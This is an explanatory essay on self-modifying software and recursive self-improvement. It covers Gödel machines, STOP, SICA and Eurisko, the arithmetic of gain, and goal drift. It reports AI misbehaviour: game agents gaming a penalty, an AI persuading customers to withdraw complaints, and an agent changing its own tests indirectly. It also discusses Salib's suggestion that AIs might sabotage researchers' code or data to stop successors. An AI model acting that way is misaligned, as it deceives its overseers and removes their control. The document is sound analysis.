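The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what it knows about the environment, and its goal. The goal is a utility function, usually the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

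*u* = expected value of *r*(now) + *r*(now + 1) + … + *r*(end),

where *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*. The searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of one particular theorem, which states that

*u*(switch to the new code now) > *u*(keep the present code).

When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the new code, which may replace anything, including the searcher.

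The right-hand side of the theorem is the utility of keeping the present code. Keeping it means continuing to search, so this utility includes the benefit of any better rewrite the machine might find later. The machine can prove the theorem only if switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, because the machine will not accept a small improvement that spoils its chances of a larger one. It could also accept a temporary loss if it could prove that the loss would lead to a larger gain later. The rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms and the original search method, so a machine with poor axioms could be optimal in this sense and still do badly.

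This applies to the program that looks for a better sorting routine each night. If a new routine saves one millisecond per list and takes ten seconds to install, the change saves time overall if the program will sort more than 10,000 lists before someone retires it. The axioms must therefore imply that the routine sorts correctly, that enough lists are likely to arrive, and that the program wouldn't do better by spending another night looking for a faster routine.

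### Why useful proofs are hard to find

A simple searcher would check every possible proof, starting with the shortest. If there are ten options for each line, there are 10<sup>20</sup> proofs of 20 lines, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 3,200 years. Checking all proofs of 30 lines would take ten billion times as long. Proofs about real programs often have thousands of lines.

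Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries short programs that generate proofs, because a short program can produce a long, repetitive proof. It builds on a method by Leonid Levin that gives each program a share of time that halves with every extra binary digit. This helps greatly with very short programs, but a 100-digit program, about as long as 12 characters of text, gets only one part in 2<sup>100</sup> of the time. If that program needs a millisecond to produce its proof, the searcher could take about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> years to find it.

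The searcher is optimal only in the O( ) sense, which ignores constant factors like this one. Schmidhuber makes the same complaint about Marcus Hutter's earlier designs, whose fixed proof searchers typically slow them down by a factor of more than 10<sup>1000</sup>. A Gödel machine could in principle replace its searcher with a faster one, but the original slow searcher has to find the proof that justifies the first replacement.

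Some improvements cannot be proved. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore a rewrite whose value depends on such a statement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. This follows from Turing's 1936 proof that no method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes. Any program can be built into a sorting routine that first runs the program and then sorts very quickly, and the routine is useful only if the program finishes.

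AI agents like those that wrote SafeJIT's proof have made proofs much easier to find. A Gödel machine with a proof searcher as good as these agents could probably justify many changes to its own software. Writing true axioms about its environment would still be difficult, and false axioms can lead to a valid proof that a harmful change is beneficial. No one has yet built a full Gödel machine that does useful work.

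### Knowledge learned from text

A language model has the broad knowledge that Lenat thought Eurisko lacked. It learns this from public code, manuals, bug reports and ordinary writing, and stores it in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody has to write 400 rules by hand, but there is also no list of rules for a person to check.

Eurisko could rewrite any of its heuristics, but it contained very little knowledge. Most coding agents use a fixed model that contains a great deal of knowledge, and they can edit only the code around it. An agent can add a tool for finding functions, or add a note to its instructions much as Eurisko added a heuristic, but it can't correct the model's errors about Python.

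STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer that Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early example. It began with a short program, the improver, that took another program and a scoring function, asked GPT-4 for several better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. The score for a new improver was the average score of the programs it produced on a training task, so each round was

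new improver = old improver applied to its own code.

GPT-4 used its knowledge of well-known search methods to design a better process of trial and error. The methods it proposed included genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which, like STOKE, sometimes accepts a worse program to escape a dead end. An improver trained on one task also did better than the original on others. The score of its programs rose from 21 to 75 per cent on a problem about satisfying many logical conditions at once, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on an assignment problem.

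When STOP used the weaker GPT-3.5, successive improvers got worse on average. This fits Lenat's view that a system that knows little has trouble learning more. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note that STOP tests a change only by its performance on outside tasks. This is very different from the Gödel machine, which makes a change only after proving that it will help.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues (2025), removed the separation between the program that does the work and the program that improves it. In each round, the best agent so far reads the results of earlier agents, picks an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The researchers then test the new version. Success counts for half of the score on a task. Low cost and speed each count for a quarter, with credit falling to zero at $10 and 300 seconds. An agent that solves a task for $2 in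 120 seconds scores 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.85. An agent that gives up immediately scores almost 0.5, about the same as one that succeeds but uses all the money and time. This scoring could have favoured agents that give up early, but in practice the success rate rose.

The share of tasks the agent solved on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17 to 53 per cent over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. The agent gave itself better ways to edit files and a tool that finds where a program defines a function or variable. It improved little on reasoning problems, where performance already depended mostly on the underlying model. It also improved much less when it started from a stronger agent in the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments, so part of the original gain probably came from fixing a crude first version.

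Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that lasting changes like SICA's are recursive only if they affect how the agent makes later updates. A better file editor plausibly does, because the agent uses it to make its next change to itself. The loop is therefore partly closed, and the model is the largest part that stays fixed.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang doubt that current models could sustain such a loop alone. They argue that a system needs a sufficiently complete description of itself to simulate and modify its own operation, and they find only partial signs of this in language models. They also point to self-improvement methods that level off after a few rounds. But much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 experiments on models far weaker than those of late 2026. Liu and colleagues conclude more narrowly that revision without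 outside evidence can fail or make answers worse, while reliable information about errors can improve them. For code, a compiler or a test can often supply that information.

CompoundingKernel, which uses a much newer model, suggests that such knowledge helps much more in writing the code than in deciding where to search next. With equal numbers of attempts, its controller was no better than a fixed formula at choosing which kernel to build on.

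### Large changes and fewer trials

An expert system with knowledge of programming can plan several changes that only work together, which blind variation rarely finds. For example, converting a program from two-digit to four-digit years means changing the code that reads dates, the code that sorts them and the code that prints them at the same time.

Lenat saw the same effect in a simulation of evolving animals. With random mutations, the animals hardly improved. Eurisko then identified which changes tended to succeed together and made them together. One animal acquired thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. The animals then improved rapidly, though Lenat gives no figures for the difference.

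Lenat and Feigenbaum give better numbers for the reduction in trials. They describe Dendral, an expert system that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one molecule, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14,715,814, and rules for reading one kind of measurement cut it to 1,284,792. Basic chemical principles removed only another 16 per cent. Rules for a second kind of measurement then left a single structure. Most of the reduction came from specific expertise, as Lenat and Feigenbaum argue it usually does.

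A coding agent similarly narrows its search when it reads an error message. If the message shows that a program tried to read past the end of a list, the agent can look for the faulty index and ignore thousands of other lines. SICA reached its best result with 15 rounds of changes. Blind mutation of the same Python code would have produced mostly programs that don't run.

These advantages depend on correct knowledge. An expert system that mistakenly rules out the correct design will never test it, while a blind search might eventually find it by chance. Eurisko's odd fleet came partly from this kind of luck. Most human players followed common sense and built large ships, but Eurisko learned the value of a tiny, unarmed ship after a lifeboat in an otherwise awful fleet turned out to be impossible to hit.

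### The cost of checking

PECOS's users could trust a program because they trusted the rules that produced it. But when a language model writes the program, people have to check each result, either by reading it or by using tests and proofs. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 35 hours to review a typical CompoundingKernel kernel.

A coordinated change is also harder to check in parts. If a program starts to fail after a blind search has made ten independent edits, an engineer can remove them one at a time until the fault disappears. This method doesn't work when the edits depend on one another, because removing any of them breaks the program. The engineer then has to understand the design, and may have to reconstruct why the system chose it.

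The agent can explain its reasons, and a good explanation saves time. But the explanation comes from the same model as the code, so one mistake can affect both. If the model wrongly treats a list as free of duplicates, it may write code that fails on them, tests that leave them out, and a comment stating that they cannot occur.

An independent check avoids some of these shared mistakes. For example, an agent built on a different AI model found the gap in SafeJIT's processor model by reviewing the proof's assumptions, which a proof checker has to take as given.

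## Which classes carry risk, and why

A program can do serious damage without becoming more capable. Attackers have broken into browsers through V8's compilers, for example, and a change of query plan stopped Clerk's sign-ins. Most self-modifying programs cannot meet the conditions for the outcomes people often worry about: a system that keeps improving itself until nobody can control it, or one whose goals change as it becomes more capable.

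### Harm that every class can cause

A bug requires only a wrong change that nobody catches. A runtime compiler can miscompile a function, a self-assembling server can pick a cache that returns the wrong file, a repair system can delete a feature, an evolved agent can break its own file editor, and a coding agent can misread a specification. Any of these mistakes can also open a security hole if an attacker can trigger it.

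A program can game its objective if the evaluator measures something slightly different from what people want. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes AI players of a video game whose training penalised them for getting killed. They found complicated sequences of actions that crashed the game just before they lost. A program can exploit a score like this without being able to change its own code. A script could even exploit a runtime compiler's crude objective by calling a useless function thousands of times, so that the engine wastes effort compiling it.

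Ordinary harm depends mostly on where people use a system and how long its changes last. A fault in a browser's generated code usually disappears when the user closes the page, though the compiler may produce it again. Faults in a program that rewrites its own files can accumulate. Yampolskiy compares them to mutations: a bug that doesn't hurt performance is hard to detect, and later versions may build on it until the software fails or wrongly evaluates its own successors. If each round of rewriting has a 2 per cent chance of adding a bug that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such bug after 50 rounds is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 per cent.

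### Four conditions for runaway improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and so on. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to any loop of this kind, including loops that soon die out, but runaway improvement requires much more than the existence of such a loop.

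For the loop to work, the changes that a system keeps have to reach its improver. The nightly sorting program's faster routines normally don't reach it. People can transfer the changes to the improver themselves, as Google's engineers do when they install AlphaEvolve's kernels, but then the loop can go no faster than those people make decisions.

The skill that improves also has to be general enough to include designing improvers. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system from DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself millions of times. According to Scientific American, it improved in days by as much as a person might in a lifetime. Each improvement gave it a stronger opponent to train against, but no amount of skill at Go would have let it redesign the way it learned. The philosopher David Chalmers raised a related worry, which Yampolskiy calls the correlation obstacle, that the abilities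 we know how to increase may not correlate with the ability to design better software. The weak correlation between the Darwin Gödel Machine agents' scores and those of their best descendants suggests that this is a practical problem.

If a system can change every part of itself, no fixed part can become a bottleneck. Suppose each round of improvement takes ten hours, with two for the improver to write a change and eight for a fixed test. Even if the improver took no time, each round would still take eight hours, so the system could complete at most 25 per cent more rounds in the same time. A fixed part can also limit ability. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved completely, so a program that already plays perfectly cannot play any better. Many fixed parts don't limit improvement, though, and Eurisko's small kernel seems to have been one of them.

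The remaining condition is that gain does not stay below one. This overlaps with the bottleneck condition, since a bottleneck eventually lowers gain below one. Checking them separately is still useful because an engineer can often find a bottleneck by reading the design, whereas measuring gain requires running the system for several rounds.

### What gain does to the total

To calculate gain, I measure here by percentages: each round's improvement is a percentage of the performance at the start of that round.

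 Yampolskiy imagines a compiler that optimises its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, with further passes approaching zero. The gain from the first pass to the second is 3/20 = 0.15. If it stays at 0.15, the third pass adds 0.45 per cent and the fourth less than 0.07 per cent, and the total stops near 24 per cent:

1.2 × 1.03 × 1.0045 × 1.000675 × … ≈ 1.24.

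If every round improves performance by 20 per cent, the gain is one, and ten rounds multiply performance by 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about 6.2. The table compares four values of gain, each starting with a 20 per cent improvement.

| Gain | First three rounds (%) | Performance after ten rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 20, 3, 0.45 | 1.24 times the start | 1.24 times |
| 0.9 | 20, 18, 16.2 | 3.4 times | 6.7 times |
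| 1 | 20, 20, 20 | 6.2 times | None |
| 1.1 | 20, 22, 24.2 | 15.6 times | None |

These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody measured them, and Yampolskiy writes that the first pass would improve the compiler "perhaps by 20%".

A gain below one guarantees a ceiling only if it stays below some fixed number less than one, and even then the ceiling may be high. At a constant gain of 0.99, performance would level off at about 190 million times its starting value, though reaching half that level would take more than 300 rounds. If gain rises towards one, there may be no ceiling. A system that adds one unit of ability, then a half, then a third, and so on will eventually pass any level, but it needs 12,367 rounds to add ten units.

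Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) analyses a similar compiler. A compiler that always finishes its search will produce the same code the second time, so it speeds itself up only once. If it normally runs out of time, a 20 per cent speed-up lets it search 20 per cent further on the next pass. If we assume, unrealistically, that searching 20 per cent further makes the speed-up 20 per cent larger, the total speed-up rises to 20 × 1.2 = 24 per cent, then 20 × 1.24 = 24.8 per cent. It approaches a limit of 25 per cent, the solution of *s* = 0.2 × (1 + *s*). *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the same debate, compares the self-optimising compiler to someone who buys a single bond and never reinvests the interest.

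Gain also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a chess program's Elo rating rises from 2,000 to 2,100 and then to 2,200. Those are increases of 5 per cent and then 4.8 per cent, so the gain is below one. But Elo is logarithmic, as Forethought points out, and each 100 points multiplies the program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8. The gain is exactly one when measured by odds. General intelligence has no scale as obvious as speed is for a compiler.

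### How long a round takes

Ten rounds of 20 per cent would be alarming if each took an hour, and fairly ordinary if each took two years. Economists often leave rounds out and write

rate of improvement = *k* × *A<sup>r</sup>*,

where *A* is the system's ability and *k* is a constant. If *r* is one, ability grows by a steady percentage. Above one, the percentage rises as the system improves, and below one it falls. In one model that Forethought discusses, AI does the research and *A* is its efficiency. There,

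*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*,

where *λ* is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and *β* is higher when new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Growth therefore speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*. With *λ* at 0.8, for instance, a *β* of 0.5 gives accelerating growth and a *β* of 1 gives slowing growth.

When *r* is above one, ability in this equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Forethought shows that this cannot happen if every round takes at least some minimum time, because only finitely many rounds can then occur before any given date. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model avoids this limit by making the rounds shorter. If AI researchers double the speed of their own computers in two years, the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings occur within four years. Real rounds include manufacturing chips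 or training models, and better software can reduce the time this takes but probably not eliminate it. A minimum round length is only partly reassuring, because growth could still be faster than exponential for a while.

### Mike Perry's program

In 1984, Mike Perry built a program for his doctorate that was meant to produce runaway self-improvement. Finney (1999) described it in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed future technology. The program had two copies, which Finney calls the doctor and the patient. The doctor changed the patient's heuristics, then gave it a problem such as finding a short route through a list of cities. The patient's performance in a fixed time served as its IQ, which helped the doctor choose its next change. After a while, the program overwrote the doctor with the improved patient and started again.

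Perry hoped for exponential growth. The improved doctor found a few more improvements, but after two or three rounds it could find none, even though its changes reached the improver and so closed the loop.

Finney offers two explanations. The program may have been stuck at a local optimum, where every small change made it worse although a very different design would have been better. Or it may have become too complicated to improve itself. To express the second idea, he divides how much smarter a program gets by how much more complicated it gets. A change that makes it 50 per cent smarter and 25 per cent more complicated scores 2, while one that makes it 20 per cent smarter and 40 per cent more complicated scores 0.5. He thinks exponential growth requires a ratio above one, because otherwise the program's complexity grows faster than its ability to understand itself.

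Finney calls this ratio "intelligence gain", but it differs from the gain from one round to the next. Suppose a program gets 20 per cent smarter and 10 per cent more complicated in one round, then 3 per cent smarter and 1.5 per cent more complicated in the next. Finney's ratio is 2 both times, but the gain from the first round to the second is only 0.15 (3 divided by 20). His ratio suggests one reason why later improvements might shrink, but they can shrink even when the ratio is high.

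Perry's program was a weak test of the general idea, as Finney acknowledges. It started very simple and could change itself in only a few ways. Perry hoped to try again on faster computers, which would help if the doctor had been running out of time, but would do little if it had already tried every change available to it.

### Checking the five classes

| Class | Do changes reach the improver? | Does the skill include designing improvers? | Is the loop free of a fixed bottleneck? | Has gain stayed at one or above? |
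|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime compilers | Only if the compiler compiles itself | No | No, the translation rules are fixed | No |
| Performance-driven restructuring | Rarely | No | No, people write the parts | No |
| Narrow code search | Sometimes, usually through people | Rarely | No, the job and the evaluator are fixed | No |
| General evolutionary learning | Yes, in agents that edit themselves | Partly | No, usually because of the language model | Not in published runs |
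| Expert systems that design code | Yes, if the design rules are writable | Partly | Not so far | Not in published runs |

Runtime compilers and restructuring systems cannot add new abilities to a program, because they are designed to make only changes that preserve its meaning. More computing power would not alter this.

The case for extra care is usually weaker for narrow code search because of the job people give it. A search for faster kernels teaches the system nothing about designing searches. If someone instead had a narrow search write better search programs, it would still have a single job, but its skill would include designing programs that improve other programs, and the case for extra care would be much stronger.

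General evolutionary learners and expert systems fail for reasons that could change. Evolved agents already work on coding, which is a large part of designing improvers. Their main bottleneck is a language model that most of them cannot alter. Letting them alter it may not be enough, since MetaRSI-v1 can update its model and its gains still shrank from stage to stage. But these results come from particular systems, and a newer model could produce different ones.

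The largest loops involve whole companies. Forethought lists several ways AI could improve later AI, including better chips, more efficient training and changes to an agent's own software. An agent can edit its software within hours, but its model limits the gains. Better chips take far longer to develop but can speed up everything that runs on them. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that recursively self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

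The speed of a runaway loop would make it dangerous even if the improved AI had no hostile aims. Forethought argues that capabilities would probably grow faster than safety research, and faster than companies and governments could respond. Larger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from the failures of intermediate ones. A single AI with the wrong goals could also corrupt every AI that followed it.

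### Whether switching on Eurisko was a risk

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that Lenat took "a real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first switched on Eurisko, because nothing like it had existed before and nobody had shown that it couldn't suddenly improve itself far beyond human ability. If it had done so, nothing in its design would have made it act in people's interests.

Yudkowsky compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They allegedly put the chance at three in a million before the first test. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, which is reason enough to do the calculation carefully. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had asked a comparable question about Eurisko. He concluded that every self-improving system, however primitive, should at least have a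 simple counter that pauses it after a sudden burst of improvements.

One weakness of the comparison is that physicists could calculate how quickly burning air would lose energy, but no theory could predict Eurisko's gain, so "tiny" was a guess. Even before Eurisko's successes, there was some evidence against a takeoff, because nearly every edit to its early heuristics had broken them. By 2008, *Recursion, Magic* described Eurisko as a system that "ran out of steam" because its changes were either blind or followed simple rules, and added that destroying the world is harder than that.

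People still disagreed a year later in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*. One participant asked whether AI could be so easy that an impressive program was only a short step from a disastrous one. Someone replied that any self-modifying program even slightly more impressive than all earlier ones had a noticeable chance of going badly wrong. Another participant had spent half an hour with Lenat's papers without working out what Eurisko's main loop did, and thought rebuilding it would take a lot of original work.

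Of the four conditions, Eurisko most clearly failed the one on gain. Lenat could have learned this only by running the program, which supports Yudkowsky's case for a safeguard that takes little effort. It does not show that the danger was ever more than remote, since Eurisko had little ability to analyze its own code.

### Diminishing returns

Many sceptics expect every self-improving system to end up like Perry's, because the easy improvements come first and later ones are rarer and smaller. Yampolskiy adds that a system may become harder to understand as it grows, until it can no longer analyse itself. Most of the measurements so far support the sceptics. But a process with diminishing returns can still produce large gains before it stops. Even at a gain of 0.9, the system in the table ends up almost seven times as capable. Yampolskiy also notes that today's systems are probably very far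 from the physical limits of computing.

Some people argue that self-improvement is impossible. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney about algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce something. Running the original program for *n* rounds recreates its *n*th version, so that version contains little more information than the original and the number *n*, which takes only 20 binary digits when *n* is one million.

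The mathematics is sound, but the measure leaves out most of what people mean by ability. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules of Go and a learning method, and used no human games. By Mahoney's measure it learned almost nothing, yet it improved from a beginner until it could defeat the versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best humans. A system that runs tests or reads error reports also takes in new information, which the proof does not account for.

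Yampolskiy also argues that a program able to rewrite itself to solve a problem could already solve that problem, since the rewriting is part of the solution. This is true only if "could" includes what the program would be able to do after rewriting itself, as well as what it can do now.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a less formal case in his New Yorker essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (Olsen, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). Chiang compares self-improving AI to a compiler that compiles itself. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* replies that the comparison is good but Chiang draws the wrong lesson from it. A self-compiling compiler can carry hidden changes from one version to the next, as Thompson's did, so the comparison should make us worry about what we can't see in an AI's successors.

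*Recursion, Magic* argues more directly that compilers stop improving because they have no information about what a program is for, so they cannot give it a better task. Chiang's comparison therefore fits the two classes whose changes must preserve meaning. A coding agent can give itself a new tool, which a compiler cannot do, and we would have to measure whether its gains shrink.

In a debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, whose tools are supposed to improve so quickly that it could take over most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of happening. Companies have always used tools to make better tools, and almost none has grown like that. *Recursion, Magic* replies that ordinary tools help with only a small part of the work. A computer mouse might make its inventor 10 per cent more productive at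 some tasks, but people still have to do the rest, and the mouse does not design better mice. This is the bottleneck condition again. Hanson's challenge is strongest against systems that still depend on people for most of each round of improvement, and it weakens as AI takes over more of the work.

### Reasons for an AI not to improve itself

Salib, a law professor, argues that AIs capable of improving themselves would often have good reasons not to. He starts from the usual case for fearing advanced AI. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and nobody knows how to make sure that it has the right goals. Salib points out that all of this applies equally to an AI that is considering whether to build a better version of itself. (He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would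 act.)

Copying an AI's scoring rule into a new version would not guarantee that the new version shares the AI's goal. Suppose training rewarded an AI for making paper clips, and it learned to value bending metal, which is how it made them. It then trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is quicker and learns to value casting. The successor does better by the scoring rule, but it will use up the metal that the original AI wants to bend.

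An AI's behaviour then depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and giving a successor the right goals. Salib thinks they will probably arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has worked out how to give an AI the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

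*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposite. AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal, but not necessarily in ways that people would like. Many improvements also pose little threat to an AI's goals. An AI could adopt a better file editor, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did, without worrying about creating a rival. Salib replies to some versions of this objection that copies of an AI might compete with it, and that even a large increase in speed could change its priorities. Neither reply applies to a change as small as a new editor.

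The argument also covers fewer systems than its title suggests. Salib excludes tools that have no model of their own goals, though he warns that people could use them to improve AI and calls this a serious danger. The exclusion leaves out compilers, restructuring systems and most code searches. The argument also offers little reassurance when people decide to train the next model. Salib suggests that AIs might coordinate to stop them, for example by adding bugs to researchers' code or corrupting their data. An AI that did this might slow down a dangerous project, but its developers would already have lost control of the AI.

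### Why goals may change with capability

Training rewards what a system does, so it can produce a system that behaves correctly for the wrong reason. Salib describes an AI that learned to open locked chests in a virtual world, using up one key for each chest. It was rewarded only for opening chests, but there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys, although half were useless. It had learned to pursue keys at least partly for their own sake, and nobody could have told this from its behaviour in the original world.

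Greater capability, like a new environment, can expose a difference between an AI's goal and its developer's. Suppose a company trains an AI to reduce the number of open customer complaints. A weak AI can close complaints only by solving the problems, so it behaves as the company wants. A more capable one might find that it can persuade customers to withdraw their complaints. Its goal could be the same as before, but it can now meet that goal without solving the problems.

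Goals can also change during further training. Training adjusts a model's parameters to favour whatever earns more reward, and a more capable system discovers more ways to earn it. The switch from bending metal to casting it is one example. In neither case does the AI need to read or edit source code. A company could make every program file read-only and still train a model whose goals differ from its predecessor's.

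Access to its own source code might help an AI keep its goals. A system that wants paper clips would expect to make fewer of them if it stopped wanting them, so it has a reason to reject that change. But this protection is not certain. Yampolskiy mentions a thought experiment by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which an agent accepts a damaging change to itself because the reward is high enough. He also suggests that an AI that becomes more rational might treat the constraints its designers added as biases and remove them.

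The risk of drifting goals therefore does not follow the five classes exactly. The self-assembling web server's objective, fast responses, is written into its code, and choosing a different cache will not give it another. Systems built around a trained model, which now include some narrow code searches as well as evolved agents and coding agents, can have goals that nobody wrote down. Tests of one version of such a system may reveal little about the next, because a stronger version can reach situations the weaker one could not. A proof about a system's goals would apply only to the version it describes, though Yampolskiy suspects that repeating the proof after a small change would be easier than starting afresh.

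## Classifying hard cases

It is debatable whether a retrained model counts as self-modifying code, because a company can retrain its model even when every program file is read-only. Four other arrangements are hard to place: an agent that edits its notes but not its model, two programs that edit each other, a program that can only start a successor, and a company whose AI helps build the next AI. The table applies the sorting questions to all five, except the question of whether a change lasts, because changes can last in every case.

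| | Retrained network | Agent that edits its notes | Two programs that edit each other | Program that starts a successor | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is writable? | The weights | Prompts, memory and saved skills | Both programs | Everything in the successor | Models, code and most tests |
| What must a change preserve? | The network's layout | Text that the model can read | The formats that the programs share | Nothing, unless someone checks | Whatever the company decides |
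| What is the evaluator? | An answer key, or the network itself | Usually the model's own judgement | Tests in each program | The original program's tests, if any | Benchmarks, experiments and staff |
| Can the system alter the evaluator? | Only if the network grades itself | Often | Yes, if either program can edit the other's tests | Yes, in the successor | Yes |
| How wide is the search space? | Any setting of the weights | Any text that fits | As wide as the two programs allow together | Any program | Any model the company can afford to train |
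| Does a kept change alter the improver? | Yes, through the training data | Yes, except for the model | Only if its effects travel all the way round | Yes, if the successor can start another | Yes, partly through people |

### A network retrained on its own outputs

A neural network calculates its output from an input using its weights, which are most of the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a network attempts 1,000 arithmetic problems each night. A short program checks its answers against a key, and a training program then adjusts the weights to make the correct solutions more likely. After a month the network is much better at arithmetic, but nobody has changed any code.

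The weights still count as code here because they encode the network's behaviour. Replacing them with random numbers would leave every program intact but make the network useless. The training program writes the weights, using the network's answers, so the two are self-modifying only when taken together.

This arrangement is closest to a narrow code search because it has one job and a fixed answer key. The fit isn't exact, because the network finds answers by trial and error, but the training program calculates how to adjust the weights instead of trying adjustments at random. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games against itself, belongs here for the same reason. A network that set itself problems in many subjects would be closer to general evolutionary learning.

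The evaluator matters more than the class. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey 1,250 papers and find that training on self-generated data works where something can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and gets worse results where nothing can. A small calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose there is no answer key, so the system asks the network each question three times and trains it on the majority answer. Suppose also that each question has two possible answers, and that after training the network gives each answer as often as it used to win the vote. If the network is right with probability *p*, its probability of being right after the next round is

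3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>.

If the network initially gets a question right 60 per cent of the time, its accuracy on that question rises to 65 per cent after one round and 97 per cent after five. If it starts at 40 per cent, its accuracy falls to 3 per cent after five rounds. The network becomes more confident in both cases, and the improvement cannot be distinguished from the damage by its answers alone.

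The loop is partly closed, since a better network produces better material for the next round but the training program stays the same. The whole arrangement very likely modifies itself, but its class is less certain, because the five classes describe programs people can read and a network's weights are not much like such programs.

### An agent that edits its prompts, memory and skills

Suppose a bookkeeping agent cannot change the model it runs on. After a few weeks, it has saved a Python script for importing bank statements, added "check the totals before sending" to its own prompt, and noted in its memory that a client's financial year ends in March.

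The script is plainly code. The line in the prompt is also an instruction, with the model as its interpreter. The note is harder to classify because it looks like ordinary data, the kind any accounting program stores, but a model may treat almost any text as guidance. If the note instead read "this client never wants to see the small invoices", it would be both a fact about the client and an instruction to leave things out. An engineer can't reliably separate facts from instructions by folder, so the whole memory belongs on the list of what the agent can write to.

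Researchers disagree about what counts as part of the model. Chen and colleagues call the prompts, tools, memory and other software around a model its "harness", and regard changes an agent makes to its harness as the most concrete form of self-rewriting. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, count prompts and memory as part of the model's state, along with some of the numbers inside the network. This disagreement barely affects the classification, because a saved prompt changes how the system behaves next time either way.

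Niu and colleagues more usefully distinguish changing an agent's persistent state from spending more computation on one answer. An agent that works out a tax bill five times and reports the most common result has not modified itself, because nothing remains afterwards. It would have modified itself if it had saved the rule "work out every tax bill five times".

This agent belongs with the expert systems that design code, because the model uses what it knows to decide what to write. It relies less on selection than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, because new notes may not be tested. If the note about the client's year-end is wrong and the year ends in April, every later set of accounts could be wrong until someone corrects the memory. As with SICA, the loop is only partly closed, because a saved rule about how to write scripts affects later scripts but the model stays fixed.

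This verdict is firm for an agent that saves scripts or edits its prompt, but reasonable people could disagree about an agent that saves only facts.

### Two programs that edit each other

Many companies use a deployment program, which installs new versions of their other software. Suppose a coding agent can't write to its own files but can edit the deployment program, and the deployment program can edit the agent's files.

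A close parallel in ordinary programming is a pair of functions, *f* and *g*, that do nothing but call each other. Neither function calls itself, but running either one will use up the computer's memory just as if it did.

An engineer can find such cases by drawing an arrow from each program to everything it can write to. If the arrows from a program lead back to it, the programs on that route form a self-modifying system. The route may include several programs, such as when one edits a second, which edits a third, which edits the first. It may also pass through a text file, if one program writes the file and another follows the instructions in it.

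The fixed part of a pair of programs is only what neither program can write to, which may be much smaller than either program's own fixed part. For example, an agent may not have permission to edit its tests. If it can edit a deployment program that can edit those tests, it can still change them indirectly.

Measuring the gain of one program at a time can also be misleading. Suppose that any improvement in the agent leads it to improve the deployment program by half as much, and any improvement in the deployment program leads to one 1.5 times as large in the agent. If the agent starts with an improvement of 20 per cent, the later ones are:

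| Program | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment program | 10% | 7.5% | 5.6% |
| Agent | 15% | 11.25% | 8.4% |

The gain for a full cycle is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so each cycle improves the system less than the one before. Someone who measured only the second step would find a gain of 1.5 and expect runaway improvement.

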